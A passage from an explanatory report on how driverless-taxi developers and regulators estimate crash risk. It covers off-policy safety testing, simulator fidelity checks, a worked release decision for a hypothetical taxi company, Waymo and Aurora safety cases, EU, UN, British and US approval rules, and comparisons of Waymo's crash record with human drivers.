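The totals count later harm slightly less than earlier harm. "Real use" was a second simulation with different settings, not a test on a physical robot. In PointGoal, for example, the motors were 10% to 30% stronger than in training, and there was a delay of one step.

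Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three benchmarks. An older method that also tests each candidate before deploying it was safe too, but barely improved on its starting policy. A method that deployed every retrained version without a test was safe only after tuning for each benchmark, and it performed worse than Dejavu. Learning directly in the real environment gave the best performance but often broke the limit. The results are encouraging, but 20 runs can't confirm a 10% guarantee, because even 20 runs without an unsafe deployment would rule out only failure chances above about 14%.

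### When the weighting breaks down

Dejavu's guarantee depends on three assumptions that a taxi company would find hard to meet:

- The starting policy is safe, either by design or according to a test on its own recordings.
- The weights never exceed a known maximum.
- Nobody used the current baseline's recordings, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose the candidate.

The experiments did not fully meet the second assumption. Tangri and Calliess capped the weights at about 2.7, and the last column of the table shows the fraction of the total weight that remained, which would be 1 if no weight had reached the cap. Capping can only make a candidate look safer than it is. In HalfCheetahVelocity, the cap removed a fifth of the weight on average. If that loss were spread evenly over the steps, then under the paper's formula the test could understate the harm by up to 20 points, when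 the limit was 5. Tangri and Calliess also measured the harm from each deployed version separately, which is better evidence that those versions were safe.

Weights become extreme when the candidate differs greatly from the baseline or when a run involves many choices, as in simulated traffic. If the baseline chooses each of two actions half the time and the candidate chooses them 55% and 45% of the time, a typical run of 1,000 choices has a weight of about 1/150.

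The weighting fails completely if the baseline is deterministic, that is, if it always takes the same action in the same state. Its recordings then contain no examples of the different actions the candidate might take. A driving system that always picks its highest-rated action is deterministic, and a company could hardly make it brake at random to collect better data. The third assumption is also hard to meet, because developers normally use recordings from their current service to improve the next version. The taxi company has no driverless service yet, so Dejavu could help only with later updates.

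Tangri and Calliess also give a formula that bounds simulator error directly, but they prefer to test on real data because even a small error makes the bound large. With the settings in their experiments, if the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by only 0.1 percentage points at each step, the real harm could exceed the simulated harm by up to 9.9 points, which is more than any of the three limits.

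### Risk estimation fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to state how closely a simulator reproduces a failure rate. A simulator has risk estimation fidelity for a tolerance ε and an error level α if

P(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α.

In the worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator must have at least a 95% probability that its true near-miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the road rate. The calculated probability is 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the simulated runs raises it to only 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes. They then simulate 50,000 scenarios and find near misses in 2.83%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%.

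That narrow interval describes the simulator. The tolerance was 2 points, so a cautious reader would allow for a real rate of nearly 5%.

This measure would give a safety case a stated limit on how much the simulated and real failure rates differ, which a credibility assessment may lack. An outsider could check the limit, and the company could recalculate it as its cars drove more miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if an assessor also had good reason to believe that the real rate was no worse than the simulated one, the company could use the same kind of reasoning as for a new software version that is no worse than the old.

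A pass can still be misleading. The simulated and real taxis could have the same number of near misses but in completely different situations. The measure also treats errors in both directions alike, although missing a real danger is much worse than predicting one that doesn't exist. And if failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator in which the taxi never crashes would agree perfectly with the road tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore regard a failed check as more informative than a passed one, and also want evidence about the simulator's physical models and how it was developed.

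### Rates near 10⁻⁷

None of these methods can confirm a rate of 10⁻⁷ serious-injury crashes per mile with a practical amount of real data. The taxi company will have 500 paired tests once it has finished those in rain at night. Even if these were random conflicts, they would probably include no crash. If neither the real nor the simulated taxi crashes in any pair, the correction and its calculated standard error are both zero, so the simulator appears to have no error.

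If 500 random pairs include no crash that the simulator missed, then by the formula for a failure-free test, such crashes could still happen in up to 0.6% of conflicts, at 95% confidence. With one conflict per 1,000 miles and one crash in ten causing a serious injury, that upper bound alone would amount to 6 × 10⁻⁷ serious-injury crashes per mile, six times the threshold.

Under the same assumptions, the threshold allows one crash per 1,000 conflicts. The company's bound for simulated crashes accounts for 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ of that, which leaves 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ for crashes the simulator misses. Ruling out a higher rate of missed crashes would take about 7,100 random pairs without one. Collecting those pairs would take 7.1 million miles on the road with nobody intervening, or nearly a year on a track with dummies at 20 tests a day.

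The company could instead ignore the simulator and require 3,000 real conflicts without a crash. This would show the same thing with less than half as much testing as the paired test, but a taxi with the forecast crash probability would pass only 22% of the time. The same taxi would pass the paired test about 70% of the time if the simulator predicted nine in ten of its real crashes.

Dejavu would need even more data. For a candidate with half the threshold rate, the paper's lower bound on the data needed is about 330 million miles at 95% confidence. This assumes that each mile is a separate recording and that the weights are capped at 2.7 as in the experiments. A fleet of 100 cars would take 15 years to drive that far.

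Luo and colleagues say their kind of validation is only part of the work, and that rare outcomes and known failure modes need separate attention. The methods are best suited to frequent events, such as late braking or slow detection. The company can correct the simulator for these events and see how the number of simulated crashes changes, but it still relies on the simulator to estimate how often late braking leads to a crash.

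### The taxi company's corrected estimate

The company finishes its paired tests and measures how much later the real taxi detects people and how much further it travels before stopping. It puts these differences into the simulator, taking the unfavourable end of each range, and reruns its conflicts. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists in rain at night increase so much that the forecast of serious-injury crashes rises by half. The company therefore allows a factor of 1.5 for simulator error in the crash probability. It allows another factor of 1.5 for the frequency of conflicts, which it knows only roughly for pedestrians and cyclists. The corrected bound is

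5.8 × 10⁻⁸ × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per mile,

which is above the threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁷.

The company also can't claim 95% confidence in this figure, because it has combined three bounds, for sampling error, conflict frequency and crash probability. Even if each is a valid 95% bound, each can be wrong 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, which guarantees only 85% confidence overall. To guarantee 95%, the company would need about 98.3% confidence in each bound. If the logarithms of the two factors have roughly normal errors, both factors would then rise to about 1.7 and the combined bound to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Allowing for errors in the injury risk curves would raise the combined bound further.

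On the other hand, multiplying the bounds assumes that all three errors reach their bounds at once. If the errors were independent, the company could combine them into a single 95% bound of about 9 × 10⁻⁸, just below the threshold. But it used the same recordings of human driving to estimate how often pedestrians step out and to model how they move. If those recordings are unrepresentative, the estimate and the model would both be wrong, so the company does not assume independence and keeps the higher figure.

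More simulation would not solve the problem, because the two factors would bring the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ even with no sampling error. Reducing both factors to 1.3 would lower the bound to 9.8 × 10⁻⁸, but that would take more test miles and more paired tests.

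## Deciding on release and satisfying the regulator

The taxi company's corrected bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ serious-injury crashes per mile is 30% above its threshold. The company can refuse to release the taxis, keep driving with operators on board to reduce the uncertainty, or let a few cars carry passengers and limit how far they drive. The company can't decide from the bound alone, because a taxi service can hurt people in ways the simulation leaves out. In many places a regulator also has to agree.

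### The estimate's place in a safety case

The UN's new rules for automated driving require manufacturers to submit a safety case made up of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The taxi company's main claim is that its cars, running this version of the software in this city, will have fewer than one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles. Four smaller claims support it.

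| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows how often conflicts arise | Recordings of human driving, and its own test drives | The test drives included few conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists |
| The taxi rarely crashes in those conflicts | 200,000 simulated conflicts with frozen software | Some kinds of conflict may be missing from the model |
| The simulator is accurate enough | 500 paired tests | The tests are too few to show how often the simulator misses a crash |
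| The injury curves fit the taxi's crashes | Records of past crashes | Human drivers usually stop after hitting someone, and the taxi may not |

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could defeat an argument. Writing the defeaters down lets a reviewer go straight to the weakest part of the safety case. In this case, a reviewer should spend more time on the paired tests than on the 200,000 simulations.

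Independent evidence is most useful when its errors would have different causes from the simulation's. A second simulator built from the same recordings of pedestrians would probably have the same errors as the first. Supervised driving in the city doesn't depend on those recordings, so it can show whether they were unrepresentative.

Companies seldom base release on the estimate alone because it covers only crashes in the conflicts they modelled. It leaves out risks such as a hacker taking control of a car, a taxi stopping in front of a fire engine, or depot staff overlooking a worn brake. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo decides whether its driverless cars are ready. They think nobody can yet combine the risks from so many sources into one number. Op den Camp and de Gelder still consider residual risk an important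 metric for approval, partly because people understand the idea of risk. A company can follow both views by making the estimated crash rate one of several requirements for release.

### Waymo's release criteria

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's general approach to its safety case. The 2025 paper lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release candidate, which is a particular combination of software, hardware, vehicle and use.

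| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Possible hazards and the measures against them | Completed analyses, with risk targets |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do | Risk ratings |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement | Completed tests |
| Collision avoidance | Crashes and injuries in conflicts that other road users start | Scores against a model of a driver |
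| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity | Rates against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Rates against targets |
| Traffic rules | Test results and predicted violations | Scores, rates and a review of sample events |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgement, informed by rates and scores |
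| High severity | Situations that could cause severe injuries | Coverage, performance and judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible result | Completed reviews |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" | Approved fixes and deadlines met |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service | Review of the monitoring programme |

The criterion closest to the taxi company's estimate is predicted collision risk. Waymo predicts a collision rate by combining real collisions and near collisions with counterfactual simulations, which replay an event to work out what would have happened under different conditions. It then compares this rate with a human rate adjusted for similar driving. Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference between the two rates, whether the new release is worse than earlier ones, and how the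 car behaves in particular kinds of interaction. One of Waymo's benchmarks for collision avoidance is a model of an unimpaired driver who always has their eyes on the conflict.

The criteria for collision avoidance, collision risk, impeded progress and traffic rules are mostly numerical. Waymo sets targets for them before each evaluation, but Favarò and colleagues (2025) leave the targets out of the paper. They want industry and regulators to agree first on which metrics to use. That is a reason not to make Waymo's targets a standard for everyone, but it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't publish them as its own.

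Waymo's procedure for deciding on release involves only people from within the company. The employee responsible for each method reports the results and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior managers reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves the targets and decides on release. A separate team of safety experts writes the safety case, and another person reviews it for bias.

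No criterion takes formal priority over the others, and the board can approve a release even if one indicator falls short. A single event can also block a release, and Favarò and colleagues (2025) report that this has happened. This flexibility makes sense because a missed target for slow driving matters less than a new type of collision with cyclists. It also gives a board under commercial pressure room to explain away a bad result. The list of criteria is public, but outsiders cannot check the targets, the results or how the board weighed them.

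The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude some conditions, such as dense fog, or release it to part of the fleet first. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage and divide those miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one. The cap limits how many people could be hurt if the forecast is wrong, though it doesn't make each mile safer. Waymo then checks whether the cars perform as the board expected, a step that already appeared in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

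### Aurora's safety case

Aurora, a US company that develops driverless lorries, organises its release decision around a safety case, which starts from the claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". The claim rests on five principles: the vehicle must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company must be trustworthy. *Welcome to Safety Case 101* explains that hundreds of smaller claims fall under these principles. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* covers testing, fault detection, the release decision and the management of later releases.

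Aurora committed to not starting driverless operations until it had closed its safety case. At the end of October 2024, it reported that the case for its route between Dallas and Houston was 97% closed. The figure measures how much of the work Aurora had finished, not how safe the lorries were, and the last 3% could have contained the hardest claims. Aurora began its driverless service in April 2025, and its *Guiding the Industry* credits the safety case framework with validating the decision.

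Aurora's rule is clearer than Waymo's overall judgement, but Aurora decides for itself when the evidence is good enough to close a claim. It publishes the top four levels of the framework, while most of the evidence belongs to the levels below. So an outsider can check whether the argument has an obvious gap, such as no claim about misuse, but not whether a claim is true. Amy Witherite, a Texas lawyer and traffic safety specialist, told the US magazine Government Technology that she was concerned about the lack of specific details in Aurora's report.

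### Approval in the European Union

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. According to the preamble to Regulation 2022/1426, automated driving systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone. The manufacturer must also submit documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk and have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The authority can therefore refuse a vehicle that passes every driving test if the documents are inadequate.

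*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that it is less clear how an authority should treat harms that don't appear in overall accident figures. For instance, a taxi that frightens cyclists off a road might improve those figures.

Driverless taxis are still subject to the small-series limit of 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the European Commission made it possible to lift this limit for automated valet parking, which it describes as the starting point for doing so. Cars with this feature can also have a human driver, and recent UN rules on steering and braking already cover such cars.

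The limit still allows considerable exposure. If 1,500 taxis drove day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would cover about 330 million miles a year. At the taxi company's threshold rate, they would have 33 serious-injury crashes. The manufacturer could register another 1,500 the following year.

The Swedish Transport Agency notes that, even with EU approval of a vehicle, each country needs its own rules on traffic, liability and use. It assumes that the EU's future rules for unlimited numbers of vehicles will resemble the current ones, with approval for particular uses in limited areas rather than for general traffic on every road.

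### The two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, countries voted at the UN in Geneva for two sets of self-driving car rules with the same content, UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation No. 185, all in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for Regulation No. 26.

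The main difference is that only the 1958 agreement provides for mutual recognition, so once one member approves a vehicle, the others accept it without checking it again. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a global regulation must consider it under its own lawmaking procedure, and companies there have to comply only if it becomes national law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China told the drafting group its national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

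Press reports give different dates for when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date roughly a month after the vote. But the period for objections runs until about the end of January 2027, and the secretary of the UNECE working party also told reporters to expect January. Under the official UN notice, the regulation won't bind countries on that date if they object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it yet.

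Approval under Regulation No. 185 involves three main checks: the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, assesses its safety case, and carries out confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor can choose test scenarios from the claims in the safety case. The assessor may run some tests in simulation if the simulator is suitable, and may test the vehicle at the edge of its operational design domain or outside it.

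The confirmatory tests can show that a safety case describes the vehicle wrongly, but they can't confirm a low crash rate. Suppose the authority tests a taxi in 50 conflicts chosen at random. A taxi that crashes in 1% of conflicts, ten times the rate the taxi company could accept, would have a 61% chance of passing without a crash. An assessor can do better by choosing the scenarios where the safety case looks weakest.

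Mutual recognition makes the first authority's judgement very important, because a weak assessment in one country could put unsafe vehicles on the roads of many others. When Switzerland asked whether a provision on authorities' competence also covered countries that receive approved vehicles, the British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant approvals. The regulation also needs some corrections. In September 2026 the UK listed requirements with no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

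### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister can authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances stated. Every authorised vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. A business that runs vehicles with nobody on board to take over also needs an operator's licence. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The full system depends on safety principles due to go before Parliament in 2027, but the Act allows separate permits for passenger services.

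Under US law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. In March 2026, Sidley noted that there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. If the taxi company used ordinary cars that already met the standards, it would not need federal approval for its driving software.

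NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has invited comments until 31 July 2027 on topics that may include safety cases, safety management and driverless deployment. Developers can also publish safety self-assessments, which NHTSA lists on its website. These inform the public, but a company that publishes a poor one, or none, can still deploy under federal law.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them. A company may need further approval when it changes its service. For example, Waymo asked the commission in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to approve an updated passenger safety plan because it was expanding its operational design domain.

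| System | Who can refuse before release | What they examine | Later control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | A national approval authority | Safety management, documents and physical tests | A limit on registrations for most uses |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The authority that grants the approval | Safety management, safety case and confirmatory tests | Monitoring reports |
| Britain | A government minister | Whether the vehicle drives safely and legally | Suspension or withdrawal |
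| US federal law | The manufacturer | Its own compliance with vehicle standards | Investigations and recalls |
| California | Two state agencies | Applications for testing, deployment and passenger service | Suspension of permits |

None of these regulatory systems requires a stated upper bound on the crash rate for driverless taxis. The taxi company would submit its bound as evidence in Europe or Britain, but under US federal law it would not have to disclose it.

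### Testing that continues on public roads

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how a driverless car will behave. The sociologist Jenna Burrell had earlier argued that people cannot see how algorithms work because companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to understand them, and learned models can be too complex even for experts. Eriksson applies her account to Regulation 2022/1426 and adds that a car's behaviour also emerges from its encounters with people and streets, which nobody can fully inspect in a laboratory.

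He identifies three changes in how regulators approve vehicles. They restrict where a vehicle may drive, test the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and rely more on road tests and surveillance after sale. The last change removes the boundary between testing and use. In his view, the public have become subjects in an indefinite experiment, while manufacturers and regulators keep adjusting the technology and the rules.

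The taxi company's situation supports his premise, because its simulations and paired tests cannot rule out a kind of crash that the simulator misses. Driving the taxis to confirm that they meet the threshold would expose the public to them.

The case for accepting some of this uncertainty on the road is that if regulators insisted on certainty before release, no driverless service could start, however safe it was, and human drivers would go on hurting people. A small service can also reveal problems that don't appear in supervised driving, such as those caused by how passengers behave with no operator in the car. Similarly, the people in the first trials of the diabetes controllers faced a risk that simulation had left uncertain.

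Those patients had agreed to take part, however, and doctors were watching them, whereas a pedestrian can't opt out of meeting a driverless taxi. Neither the benefits of the technology nor the fact that certainty is impossible answers this objection, but the conditions of release can make the risk easier to justify. A company should limit the exposure, publish its forecast beforehand and state which results would make it stop. Somebody outside the company should be able to see those results and halt the service. Without these conditions, a company that says it is "learning on the road" may reconsider the release only after a bad crash.

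### Evidence after a software update

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) commits the company to repeating its readiness analysis before safety-relevant software updates and before expanding to new areas or types of vehicle. Favarò and colleagues (2025) explain that Waymo combines tests of the new version with whatever data from earlier versions is still relevant to how the new one behaves. How much reviewers rely on the older data depends on how much has changed, and the changes may lower their confidence in the prediction.

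For the taxi company, the evidence ages at different speeds.

| Evidence | After a software update | On moving to another city |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conflicts | Use the old count as a guide, and check it with new driving | Count again |
| Simulated crash probability | Estimate again, including with unseen conflicts | Estimate again with local conflicts |
| Paired tests of detection | Repeat if the perception software has changed | Add local weather, streets and road users |
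| Measurements of brakes and tyres | Keep if the vehicle and its braking controls are the same | Keep if the roads and climate are similar |
| Injury risk curves | Keep, but check that the mix of crashes is similar | Check impact speeds and who is on the streets |
| Audit of safety management | Keep while the procedures stay the same | Extend to the new depot and staff |

The difficult question is who decides that an update is not safety-relevant. An engineer who changes the door chime can usually show that the change doesn't affect driving. Retraining a perception network on even a few thousand new images can make the car drive worse in some situations. The company should therefore treat any retraining of the driving software as safety-relevant and rerun the simulated conflicts. Even if the total number of crashes falls, it should examine each conflict in which only the new version crashes.

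Aurora plans a separate safety case for each use, vehicle type and operational design domain. Many claims can carry over, so a new case for the same lorry on another route need not repeat every test. But engineers may copy an old claim without noticing that its evidence depended on the old route.

Frequent updates are also a problem for regulators. Type approval applies to a specified system, and a manufacturer normally has to go back to the authority if a change affects what the authority approved. The Netherlands has suggested that manufacturers run an audited AI management system, covering data, training, testing and changes to a model, so that authorities wouldn't have to approve each model update. This would let companies fix faults quickly, and it recognizes that no authority could examine a new model in depth every week. But an audit of the procedure doesn't show that a particular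 update is safe. The proposal would be more convincing if the manufacturer also had to report the results of a fixed set of tests for every update and get a new approval if the results were worse than a stated limit.

### The taxi company's decision

The company first considers releasing ten taxis now for a combined million miles. If their true rate of serious-injury crashes were 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, they would have a 12% chance of at least one. Over the same distance, human drivers would have 0.2 on average, and the taxis would have 0.05 at the forecast rate. Waiting a few months would therefore lead to at most a small fraction of an extra crash on average, so the company chooses to drive more under supervision.

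It decides in advance to drive 500,000 miles. With 20 cars averaging 25 miles per hour for ten hours a day, this takes 100 days. The forecast predicts 500 conflicts and the cars have 520. If conflicts arise independently, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 559, which is 1.12 times the prediction. The factor for conflict frequency falls from 1.5 to 1.12. Using the sampling bound before rounding, the new result is

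5.82 × 10⁻⁸ × 1.5 × 1.12 ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ per mile,

which is just below the threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁷. Twenty more conflicts would have put it above. The other factor of 1.5, for simulator error, hasn't changed, because operators stepped in before the cars could show whether they would have crashed. As before, the company can't claim 95% confidence in the combined figure.

The total count is also a weak check on the predicted harm, because only 26 of the 520 conflicts involved pedestrians or cyclists, and those conflicts account for most of that harm. If the company weighted each type of conflict by its share of the harm, the factor would be about 1.25, even though every type was only 4% more common than predicted. The bound would then be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the company would fail.

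The Safety Board at a company like Waymo could respond by changing the terms of release, and the taxi company does this. It estimates that rain at night accounts for about half of the corrected forecast, so it releases ten cars for a million miles but doesn't let them carry passengers in rain after dark. If it starts to rain during a trip, the taxi finishes the trip at reduced speed or stops somewhere safe, so a little of the risk remains. The cars still drive with operators on rainy nights so that the company can keep counting conflicts in those conditions.

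A million miles without a serious-injury crash would rule out only crash rates above 3 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, which is 30 times the threshold. Those miles would provide much better evidence about conflicts, because the cars should have about 1,000 of them. If conflicts of every type stayed 4% more common than predicted, the weighted bound for the full service would fall below the threshold after about 2 million miles, including the supervised ones. The company therefore needs at least one more stage before it can consider carrying passengers on rainy nights.

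## Comparing predicted risk with harm after release

The taxi company has released ten cars based on a forecast. To check the forecast, it must compare the predicted rate of harm with the observed rate, for the same software in the same conditions. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for a real service, because companies seldom publish both numbers.

Some researchers publish only a forecast. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator, reports about 6,000 simulated episodes with Autoware Universe, which is open-source driving software. It estimates 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate it uses for comparison. The estimate leaves out perception errors because the simulator gave the planning software the true positions of everything around the car. Checking the estimate would require a crash record for the same software version on real roads.

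Waymo publishes its crash record but not the predicted collision rates it uses in its release decisions. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, it was already estimating such rates by 2020.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) came closer to publishing both predicted risk and actual harm. When an operator had taken over from a car near Phoenix, Waymo simulated what the car would otherwise have done with the software it was running at the time and, if necessary, how other road users would have reacted. It reported the simulated collisions alongside the real ones. But because the operators had taken over, nobody could observe whether the simulated collisions would really have happened.

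### Fatal crashes replayed in simulation

Waymo has also published simulations of what its software would have done in fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. It excluded crashes with missing records, vehicles unlike Waymo's or roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, leaving 72. An outside engineering firm worked out how each vehicle had moved, without knowing what the reconstructions were for.

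In each crash, the researchers identified an initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, and usually a responder, who had to react. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which was the initiator in 52 simulations and the responder in 39. The simulated car started far enough away to drive normally, on a course that would lead to a similar crash if it did not react. The other vehicle took no evasive action. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

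In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes, for example by stopping at a red light that the human had run. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and made four others less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

The 82% is based on only 39 responder cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 66% to 92%. Scanlon and colleagues also used a single reconstruction of each crash, left out most of the surrounding traffic and simulated the sensors at their average performance. Some crashes that the software narrowly avoided in simulation might therefore have happened with slightly different timing or a worse view. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) criticises cruder methods, which ignore perception or replace it with a simple correction factor.

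The study also leaves out crashes that only the software would cause, as Scanlon and colleagues (2021) acknowledge. A computer that replaces a drunk driver prevents the drunk driver's crash, but it may make mistakes that no human would. The 82% and 100% are predictions about human crashes, so a company could not use them to forecast its own crash rate.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the software with Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver who is always attentive, unlike any real driver. In 16 conflicts based on the Chandler crashes, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model removed 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk.

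The 16 conflicts appear to come from the original 39 responder cases, because 16 remain after removing the three collisions from behind and the 20 crashes that the software avoided without an urgent manoeuvre. The second study therefore adds a stricter comparison but probably no new crashes. The difference in collisions prevented is only two cases, which could easily be due to chance.

### The record on the road

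The latest peer-reviewed analysis of Waymo's driverless crashes, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found significantly lower rates than the human benchmarks for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the benchmark (95% interval, 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

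Waymo has since extended the data to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The update uses the same methods but has not itself been peer reviewed. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

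| Crashes with | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

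Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The 95% upper bound is 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, less than a third of the hypothetical taxi company's threshold. However, Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown if it cannot get the report. With so few serious crashes, one or two missing reports would change the rate considerably.

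The record can also be set beside the Chandler simulations by type of crash.

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes avoided in simulation | Reduction in injury crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 2 of 5 (40%) | 48% |

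The two columns agree surprisingly well, given that the simulations start from fatal crashes in one city and use software from 2021, while the road data cover all injuries in five areas over several years. In both, rear-end crashes are the hardest to eliminate, but this was predictable, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it. The agreement is some evidence that the simulated car responds to other people's mistakes much as the real one does.

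It does not validate Waymo's forecast of its own crash rate. If Waymo had predicted 15 serious crashes in these miles, the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of five even though the release was a success. An error that large would matter for the next version or city, where the margin might be smaller.

### Disputes about the crash figures

Waymo employees wrote the main studies, so readers have reason to look for other evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%.

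*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. The study is only partly independent because the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo.

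The choice of benchmark matters more in some cities than in others. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes, but Waymo's human benchmark is also much higher in San Francisco (6.71 injury crashes per million miles) than in Phoenix (1.95). This is partly because Waymo adjusts the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and denser areas usually have more crashes. This adjustment is sensible, but it makes the result depend on how well the model of local crash risk works.

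Waymo can also be compared with professional drivers. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong. If Waymo's count of three serious crashes is right, the for-hire fleet would need a rate below about one per 400 million miles for the difference to be statistically significant. That would be extremely low for city driving, so the two sides are probably counting different crashes.

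Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that the evidence is not good enough to call robotaxis safer. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that Waymo's rate of serious injuries per mile is about a tenth of the human rate. The reply is convincing for serious injuries, but Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that even 271 million miles without a death would barely show that Waymo was better than human drivers.

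The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo argues that recent versions account for most of the miles and that dividing the data would make the results less certain. Both points are true, but they mean that the good average is weak evidence about the newest release. In December 2025, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, a new version that stayed in use for two months and had five times Waymo's average rate of serious crashes would still have a 38% chance of having no serious crashes.

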